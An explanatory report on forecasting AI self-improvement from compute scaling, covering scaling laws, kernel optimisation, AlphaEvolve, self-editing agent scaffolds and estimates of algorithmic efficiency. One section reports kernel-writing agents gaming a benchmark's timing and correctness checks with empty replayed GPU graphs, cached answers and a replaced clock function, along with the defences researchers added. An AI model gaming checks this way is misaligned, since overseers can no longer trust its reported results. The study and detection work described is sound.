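# Can AI Self-Improvement Through Software Be Forecast From Compute Scaling?

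## What does it mean to forecast AI self-improvement from compute?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Some of this work improves hardware, the chips on which AI runs. The rest improves software, meaning the training methods, data and code that turn a given amount of computation into a capable system. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a laboratory can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A runaway feedback loop, if one is possible, would therefore probably start in software. Forecasters want to predict such a loop, and much of their best data is on computing power. The research group Epoch AI, for instance,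 reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### What laboratories use compute for

Compute is the amount of calculation that chips do, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A present-day AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which training sets. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text from an enormous collection, and the training process adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as intended. Training compute is the total used in these stages. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, whether it is answering the public's questions or working for the laboratory as an automated researcher. Experimental compute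 is what researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to training a model for release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of that spending went to final training runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and the final runs behind its released models took 9.6 percent of it. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does, so the final run's share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

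This split makes it ambiguous to say that compute is "standing still". A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could still make its next training run several times larger by taking chips away from experiments or by training for longer. Neither could continue indefinitely, and the first would mean giving up some research. Forecasters who hold compute fixed have to specify whether they mean the stock of chips, the compute used in a training run or the compute used for experiments.

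### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The performance measure is often pretraining loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text, so that lower is better. In its simplest form the law reads

loss = floor + k × (training compute)^(−α)

where the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of small training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute then removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor; with α at 0.05, for example, about 11 percent. A laboratory can draw the curve from cheap models and read off roughly what a far more expensive one will achieve.

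Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn much of what makes them useful. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that scaling laws are highly predictive over a limited range of extrapolation, and that simple ones break down in some cases.

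To measure capability more broadly, forecasters use scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relationship between ECI and training compute has looked close to a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The slope it takes from Epoch AI's work is equivalent to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

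Software progress is measured as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new training method matches last year's model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues explain that a fleet of chips with better algorithms is comparable to a larger fleet without them.

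If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. These numbers are close to real estimates. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the resulting 11.25 down to 10. Epoch AI has put the factor for algorithms nearer 6. On the slope given above, twelvefold growth corresponds to about 16 ECI points a year, 9 from training compute and 7 from algorithmic efficiency. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. This match supports the method only loosely, because the inputs are round numbers and models without reasoning gained just 6 points a year.

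If the hardware stays fixed, the factor of 4 drops to 1, and the old trend leaves at most the factor of 3 from software improvements. It may leave less, because laboratories found those improvements while their experimental compute was growing, and because some of them may help only in larger training runs. Getting more than 3 would require faster research than before, and AI systems that do research are the obvious candidate for providing it.

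### From Good's argument to an acceleration

The idea that machines might speed up their own development predates all of these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

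The premises do not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none ever gets more than 20 points above the starting level. Good also needed a claim about how large a gain in the next machine a given gain in the current one makes possible.

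Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw this as the open problem. Cunningham and colleagues credit his work of 2001 and 2008, which extended Good's argument, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and plausibly with coining it. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he expected a process that improves itself either to stall or to accelerate out of control, with hardly any chance that it would match the pace of ordinary human progress. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes a wider range of cases. If ever larger investments of computing power bring only small gains in performance, self-improvement dies out. If AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have long reinvested their discoveries, growth stays roughly exponential, perhaps at a higher rate. If AI systems can reinvest their gains in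 larger and faster minds, which human inventors have never been able to do with their own brains, an intelligence explosion follows.

Writers have since used the term for quite different claims. The evaluation organisation METR found that some use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models, some for fully autonomous improvement, and others for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Much of the confusion comes from treating three different situations as one.

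An AI system may edit its own tools or code, for example by rewriting the program that passes it instructions and connects it to other software, or by speeding up the code it runs on. Such an improvement need not lead to further ones. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, can process its own source code and produce a faster compiler, but running the faster compiler on the same source code produces an identical compiler.

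A laboratory's AI may help build the next model, or build it alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Anthropic had not reached that point, though by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Cunningham and colleagues define a related threshold, at which AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. A laboratory could pass this threshold and still employ people for years because of regulation or slow adoption.

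Progress may instead keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. This is self-sustaining acceleration, and when software alone drives it, the literature calls it a software intelligence explosion. Human researchers can still be involved, as long as their number and the amount of physical compute stay constant. Acceleration could in principle begin before AI has taken over all of the research, and full automation might not produce acceleration that lasts.

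People most often overlook that last possibility. Chan and colleagues think that a single leading developer's present compute could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Replacing a few thousand people with such a workforce would probably cause one large increase in the rate of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, each round of improvements has to strengthen the workforce by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next round. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts. Experiments still need compute, training still needs data, and a three-month training run holds up everyone waiting for its result. A laboratory might hand all of its research to AI, make several years' progress in one, and then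 slow down again.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" strictly, to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it loosely, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become infinite; the model must stop describing the world by the date when it predicts infinity. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date, as it must be if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time. The loose meaning is the one that matters for preparing for the consequences.

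### What a scaling law leaves open

In symbols, a scaling law for effective compute gives capability C as a function of algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T:

C = f(A × T)

If T is fixed, someone who knew how much A would rise could still use the formula to predict capability, provided that tripling efficiency raises capability as much as tripling compute. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption in their estimates but cite evidence against it.

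However, the formula doesn't include researchers or time, so it doesn't determine how fast A rises. That depends on a second relation, between the rate of software improvement and the inputs to research: people, experimental compute, earlier discoveries, and the capability of the AI systems that take part. Together, the two relations form a feedback loop, in which a higher A raises C and a higher C speeds up the growth of A. Scaling laws cover only the first half of this loop, so forecasting self-improvement requires another source for the second half.

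Past efficiency gains are awkward evidence for a forecast because they came while training runs, chip stocks and research staffs were all growing several-fold, so the record contains no period in which software advanced on fixed hardware. Ord observes that recent models of the software feedback loop often track computational efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. He says they describe "an efficiency explosion", and a million copies of today's model may be a poor substitute for one model that has better ideas. Scaling laws fitted to pretraining loss also do not establish what reinforcement learning adds, and developers have published little about how that stage scales.

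Someone who had both halves of the loop would still have to predict separately whether acceleration occurs, when it starts, how fast it goes and where it stops. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Enrico Fermi calculated that the reaction in his pile of uranium and graphite would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and in December 1942 he started and stopped it under close control. He could do that because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Nobody understands as well how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, so Yudkowsky hopes for an answer on whether acceleration will occur but doubts that anyone can predict when it will start.

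Forecasting the speed of self-improvement also requires knowing how long each round of improvement takes. The neutron count in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, and it rose that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without the delay, the same slight surplus of neutrons would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. In AI development, the delay is the length of one round, which may be hours for a rewritten tool and months for a newly trained model.

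Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth to bend into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity, but they consider it unknown where the bend will come. The limit on improvement varies greatly between pieces of software. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level chip code running at 50 percent efficiency can improve only by a factor of two, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Without an estimate of the limit, a prediction that progress will accelerate is consistent both with algorithmic efficiency doubling and then stalling and with it rising a millionfold.

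## How can an AI system get more capability from the hardware it already has?

How far software can improve on fixed chips depends on where the improvement happens. A chip has a peak rate, the number of arithmetic operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. Real programs run below that rate, and developers can also often reach the same result with fewer operations. Both facts appear in a simple identity for the time a training run takes:

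training time = operations needed ÷ (peak rate × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the hardware's peak rate that the software achieves, so it can never exceed 1. Low-level software improvements mostly raise utilisation. Better training methods and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and nobody knows how far that number can fall. Developers can also get more from a trained model without changing it, by improving the software around it or running it for longer.

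### Kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices). Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or on similar chips such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their arithmetic units are so fast that they often sit idle while numbers arrive from memory. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip designer NVIDIA, therefore calculate the shortest possible running time of a kernel from two quantities:

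shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory. It can limit the speed of attention, the step in which a language model weighs each fragment of a text against the others. A plain attention kernel writes a score for every pair of fragments to memory, or 67 million scores for a text of 8,192 fragments. FlashAttention, the usual design today, works through the scores in small tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores them all. *AVO* (2026) explains that this moves the bottleneck from memory bandwidth to arithmetic. Cutting memory traffic further then gains little.

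The best-documented case of an AI system speeding up its own training is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built at Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better versions go into later prompts for Gemini to build on.

Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel splits a large multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks the tile sizes for each input shape. The team collected input shapes from the kernel's real users, let AlphaEvolve optimise on half of them using timings from real TPUs, and kept the other half for testing. Because only the tile sizes changed, the arithmetic stayed correct whatever AlphaEvolve proposed. The *AlphaEvolve*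 white paper reports that the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent. The search took days and replaced engineering work that would have taken several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Agents now write code that is comfortably faster than general-purpose code but still tends to be slower than the best specialist code. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 tool calls per kernel to write faster code for Arm processors. The best results averaged 2.74 times the speed of ncnn, a widely used library, but only 0.70 times the speed of six kernels that Arm's engineers tuned by hand. On Arm's newest matrix instructions, which require an unfamiliar style of programming, the agents' code was far slower than the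 experts'.

*JAXBench* (2026) found a similar gap on TPUs. Across eight kernels, hand-tuned versions averaged a 2.08-fold speed-up over the compiler's output, while the best agent's averaged 1.60-fold. The agent beat the hand-tuned version on two kernels and produced no correct version of two others. It used Gemini 3 Flash, a comparatively cheap model, so a stronger one might close some of the gap. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that at Meta, production workloads ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast and development time fell from weeks to hours.

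Such speedups depend as much on how inefficient the starting code was as on the agent's skill. Lin and colleagues measured how much faster agent-written kernels ran than plain reference versions and how close they came to the hardware limit, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.10). A kernel could run ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware limit allows.

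Tuning any single kernel therefore gives a one-time gain. New slack keeps appearing because kernels must be retuned for every generation of hardware, as *KREX* (2026) notes, and because new model designs bring new operations. Lin and colleagues write that one leading model may contain dozens of operations that need specialised kernels. If the hardware stopped changing, new slack would come only from new model designs.

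### Kernels that cheat the test

Timing a kernel is quick, and its output can be checked against that of a slower, trusted version. An agent can therefore try thousands of variants without human review. It can also find ways to score well without producing a faster kernel, which researchers call reward hacking. When Lin and colleagues ran their own kernel-writing agents across the benchmark, they flagged 14.5 percent of the submissions for reward hacking.

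One of these kernels relied on a GPU feature that records a sequence of operations once and then replays it. During the recording pass, the kernel did the calculation and filled the output with correct results, so it passed the correctness check. But because of a flaw in the setup code, the calculation wasn't recorded. The benchmark then timed the replays, which did no work and finished almost instantly. Other agents returned a saved copy of the answer from the first run, or replaced the function that reads the clock.

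Lin and colleagues responded by randomising inputs, checking for tampering with the clock, and having a language model inspect the code before it runs. A person also reviews any kernel that would become a new baseline. The credibility of a reported speed-up depends on how well it was checked. AI has advanced quickly in this area mainly because automatic checking takes few resources, but it takes more as agents get better at finding loopholes.

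### Compilers, schedulers and number formats

Developers write some kernels by hand and leave others to a compiler, which translates their description of a model into instructions for the chip. The compiler also merges operations to avoid sending intermediate results to memory and back. *Nautilus* (2026), a compiler that automates the choice of which operations to merge, produced attention kernels up to 23 percent faster than those of other leading compilers on one NVIDIA chip and up to 42 percent faster on another.

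AlphaEvolve can also edit a compiler's output directly. It took the code that Google's compiler had generated for FlashAttention, in a model that serves users at large scale, and made the kernel 32 percent faster and the steps before and after it 15 percent faster. Every change had to reproduce the original results on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. If developers build such an optimization into the compiler, it benefits every current and future program that uses the same pattern. Further gains then have to come from whatever inefficiency remains.

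A scheduler decides which machine in a data centre runs which job. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors are stranded because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve found a short scoring formula for Google's scheduler that favours machines where a job would take similar fractions of the free processor capacity and the free memory. Google developed the formula in a simulator using records of past workloads, tested it on more recent ones, and then rolled it out across its data centres. Measurements across Google's machines showed that it recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. The saving continues for as long as the formula stays in use, but no scheduler can recover more than the capacity that would otherwise be stranded.

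Much more GPU capacity may go unused elsewhere, some of it because of AI agents. On the production platform that *KREX* describes, users submit more than 300,000 kernel tests a day, and at peak hours the queued requests need 4.8 times the GPUs available. Yet when an agent reserves a GPU for a whole session, GPU commands fill only 19.3 percent of the time, and the GPU is active for only 17.4 percent of that, or about 3 percent of the session. For most of the remaining time, the GPU is idle while the language model generates its output. Letting several agents share a GPU could recover much of this time without making any kernel faster.

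Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. They have moved much of their work from 32-bit numbers to 16 and 8 bits, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support a 4-bit format. Narrower numbers use less memory and bandwidth, and a chip with suitable circuits does roughly twice as many operations per second each time the width halves. This raises the peak rate in the identity above. However, the chip must already have those circuits, and from 4 bits the width can be halved only twice more before it reaches 1 bit.

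A lower-precision kernel's speed is easy to confirm, but it is much harder to know whether its rounding errors matter, since they can build up across a whole model. Lin and colleagues list secretly computing in 16 bits and converting the result back to 32 as cheating, but they allow it for some problems if the output stays within tight tolerances. The change is the same in both cases, and its value depends on whether the model still works.

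### Cheaper inference

When inference takes less chip time, a laboratory can run more automated researchers on the same hardware. Reinforcement learning also takes less chip time, because the model has to produce many attempts at each problem before training can reward the good ones. Developers can reduce inference time by using faster kernels, processing many requests together, saving intermediate results for reuse, or passing easy requests to a smaller model.

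Huang and colleagues tested whether faster kernels make whole models faster. Two language models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast with agent-written kernels as with the fast version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. If a change leaves the model's output the same, a developer only needs to time it. Replacing a large model with a smaller one also requires testing on a wide range of tasks, because the smaller model may fail on the rare, difficult requests that matter for research.

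Inference software has many layers, so developers can repeatedly find ways to make it more efficient. Most of these gains contribute only to Ord's "efficiency explosion", since they add AI labour without improving the model's ideas.

### Training methods and data

A training recipe includes the model's architecture, the rule that adjusts its numbers after each error, and the training settings. A better recipe reaches a given loss with fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, far more than better kernels alone could have produced. Recipes have kept improving because each new method changes what developers can try next, and because recipes have no obvious limit comparable to the chip's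 peak rate.

Testing a training recipe takes much more compute than testing a kernel. A researcher has to train a model with the recipe, and a method that outperforms others on small models may not do so on large ones, so a decisive test can take as much compute as the training run it is meant to improve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with inference than with architectures, because inference improvements take less compute to check.

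Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality. This is far more than the 1 percent gain on Gemini. Klarna's training code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had already spent years optimising.

Better data can also reduce the training needed. Developers filter out poor text, generate artificial examples, and build environments for reinforcement learning, which are sets of tasks with automatic graders. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In their view, filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time boost. Developers may be able to keep expanding the data supply for later training stages, and AI systems could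 help design that data. Developers usually test new data by training a model on it, and generating the data takes inference compute, so both steps take up time on a fixed stock of chips.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could improve by editing its own scaffold. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming problems instead.

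The experiment began with a single agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The software then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. The underlying model stayed the same throughout.

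The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had modified themselves to use more precise editing tools, take account of earlier failed attempts, and produce several solutions and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Performance improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off. Becoming better at programming therefore seems to have made the agents better at improving themselves, which is a small case of feedback. A version without the archive, in which each agent could build only on the latest one, also did worse, because one bad modification held back all the later agents.

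Other results suggest that the scaffold mainly let the model use ability it already had. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19 percent with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the score rose only from 23 to 33 percent. The improvements also carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 percent, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 percent.

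A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent remained behind the leading proprietary systems of the time. Anthropic notes that newer models have since approached the maximum score on the benchmark. Scaffold improvements can be checked with a benchmark run, which takes far fewer resources than training a model. These improvements can accumulate over many rounds, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen model limits how much they can improve the agent.

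Later systems can change more of the self-improvement process. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to choose which agents to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

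### More copies and longer runs

A laboratory can also get more from a finished model by running more copies of it or giving it more time. Extra attempts help most when good answers are easy to recognise. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked in parallel on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that better supervision could close, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

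On a fixed stock of chips, running another copy of an AI system takes compute from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it cannot keep growing at that rate for long. To repeat the gain, a laboratory would have to reduce the compute each copy uses or buy more chips.

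### Ceilings and growth spurts

In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

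That is a 17-fold rise in eleven months, but projecting it forward could overshoot what the hardware allows. If the starting code ran at 1 percent of the chip's peak rate, better utilisation could make it at most 100 times faster, however capable the model, while the projection would put the next year's model near 900-fold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. Comparisons between models, or between a model and a person, are more informative because everyone starts from the same code, and they show a large gain in skill at this kind of task.

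A kernel that runs at half the chip's peak rate can be sped up at most twofold, and a whole training run gains less than that because each kernel takes up only part of the running time. Suppose a job has two parts that each take half the time, and AI makes one of them 10 times faster. The total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the whole job runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the improved part took no time, the job would run only twice as fast, because the other half would remain.

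The same arithmetic explains why a 23 percent faster kernel saved only 1 percent of Gemini's training time. A kernel that works 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. Since this shortened the whole run by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up a little over 5 percent of it (0.053 × 0.19 ≈ 0.01). Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 percent. Tripling algorithmic efficiency through 1 percent savings alone would take roughly 110 of them.

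Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. This applies to organisations too. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing much more code, human review became a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why AI progress may come in "growth spurts". In their example, the compute costs of two necessary processes add up:

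1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall algorithmic efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI cannot yet improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the process it can. If A₁ and A₂ start out equal, a 1 percent rise in A₂ raises A by 0.5 percent. After A₂ has improved tenfold, another 1 percent rise in A₂ raises A by only 0.09 percent. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ (the percentage change in A for a 1 percent change in A₂) has fallen, even though AI is as good at improving A₂ as before.

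Suppose A₂ doubles every year. Overall efficiency then grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 11 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth. A forecast based only on the first year would be far too high, and tracking A₂ alone would miss the slowdown. If AI then learned to improve the other process, a new spurt of growth would begin. The argument about checking costs implies that these spurts should come first in kernels and inference and later, if at all, in architectures.

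Adding up the ceilings of today's components would give too low a limit, because a new algorithm can change what the components have to do. In *Xe-Forge* (2026), language models optimised kernels for Intel GPUs. Most of the kernels in one comparison ran close to the chip's ceiling of 160 trillion operations a second, but a few appeared to exceed it because they used a reorganised calculation that needed fewer operations than the benchmark assumed.

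AlphaEvolve made a small advance of this kind when it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dates from 1969. Gains in different terms of the identity multiply, so halving the operations needed and doubling utilisation cuts training time to a quarter.

Forecasting overall efficiency from local speed-ups would require knowing what share of compute each component uses, how much room for improvement it has left, and how often new methods create more room. Laboratories publish little of this information. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which types of algorithm gain most from AI-assisted research, which would at least show whether the gains are spreading from kernels and inference to the current bottlenecks.

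## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Forecasters can estimate software progress from finished models alone, without adding up the separate gains from kernels, data and training recipes. They choose a level of capability, such as a pretraining loss or benchmark score, find the training compute that each generation of models needed to reach it, and fit a rate to the decline. If a 2023 model took 10^25 operations to reach that level and a 2025 model took 10^24, the compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency rose at the same rate.

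Central estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling range from about 2.5-fold to 20-fold a year, and forecasts are very sensitive to the difference. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used simulations to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

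### Fitting a rate

Anson Ho calls the simplest approach "lines on a graph" in a 2026 article in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI. A researcher picks a narrow band of capability, finds models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measures how fast the compute falls. This requires few assumptions about how compute relates to capability, but a band usually contains only a few models, so the estimates can be extreme. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho discards such results as outliers and looks at the median across many bands.

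The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once. A simple version is

C = a + b × log₁₀(T) + c × t

where C is a model's capability score, T is its training compute and t is its release date in years. The constant b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and c is the number of points that a year of software progress adds at the same compute. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 10^(c/b) each year. With b at 15 ECI points and c at 7, the factor is about 2.9.

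This approach uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on the form of the equation. The version above assumes that b never changes and that every company has equally good software on any given date. Ho made the second assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. For instance, if the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the benefit of their methods will look like a benefit of compute.

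Another way to estimate efficiency gains is to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to work out how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match its score. The result implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

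All of these methods rely on models that companies happened to train. Forecasters would most like to know what GPT-4 would have achieved with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day, but nobody has published that comparison. Companies also rarely disclose their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers seldom have a long series of models with both known training compute and scores on the same benchmark.

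### The estimates compared

Several analyses of a possible intelligence explosion start from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to pretraining results and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year. They left out post-training, so their figure best describes progress before reasoning models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) separated the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, into a part due to compute and a part due to software. Their central estimate was also about 3-fold a year.

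*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a main estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year. It also gets 20-fold from an ordinary least-squares fit and about 10-fold from comparing models directly, with individual comparisons ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The central estimate therefore varies by more than a factor of three depending on the method. Aaron Scher (2025) drew lines through models at various capability levels and found a median of 16-fold.

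In his 2026 essay, Ho weighs this evidence and guesses that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls 10-fold a year. His 80 percent interval is 2- to 50-fold, and he says his guess might change from one day to the next.

Two narrower measurements give slower declines. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. For inference, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 1.17 log points a year, or about 3.2-fold (e^1.17). At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could run about 3.2 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year.

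| Estimate | What stays fixed | Method | Gain per year (interval) | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 comparison, in Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's pretraining loss | Training times, 2019 and 2026 | 2.55 | 17 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining performance | Statistical model | 3 (1.5–64) | 27 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | Statistical model | 3 (2–40) | 27 |
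| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond score | Inference compute over time | 3.2 | 33 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | Statistical model | 6 (2–50) | 216 |
| Ho (2026) | Overall capability | Judgement | 10 (2–50) | 1,000 |
| Scher | Capability level | Lines on a graph | 16 | 4,096 |

The rows measure different things. A modern developer can reach GPT-2's loss with a tiny training run, so the first row misses methods that help only at large scale. It also measures time, so it includes gains from faster kernels, which don't change the number of operations. A forecaster can use the GPQA Diamond row to estimate how quickly a laboratory could multiply its automated researchers, while the other rows measure the resources needed to train a model.

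Modest differences in the annual rate compound quickly. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 operations today. If that requirement fell 3-fold a year, the capability would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, 27 times less. If it fell 10-fold a year, the capability would take 10^23, 1,000 times less. For a laboratory that kept its training runs the same size, the slope of 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute would imply a rise of about 21 points in the first case and 45 in the second. That difference is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of the leading models. Ho's 80 percent interval is much wider, from 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years.

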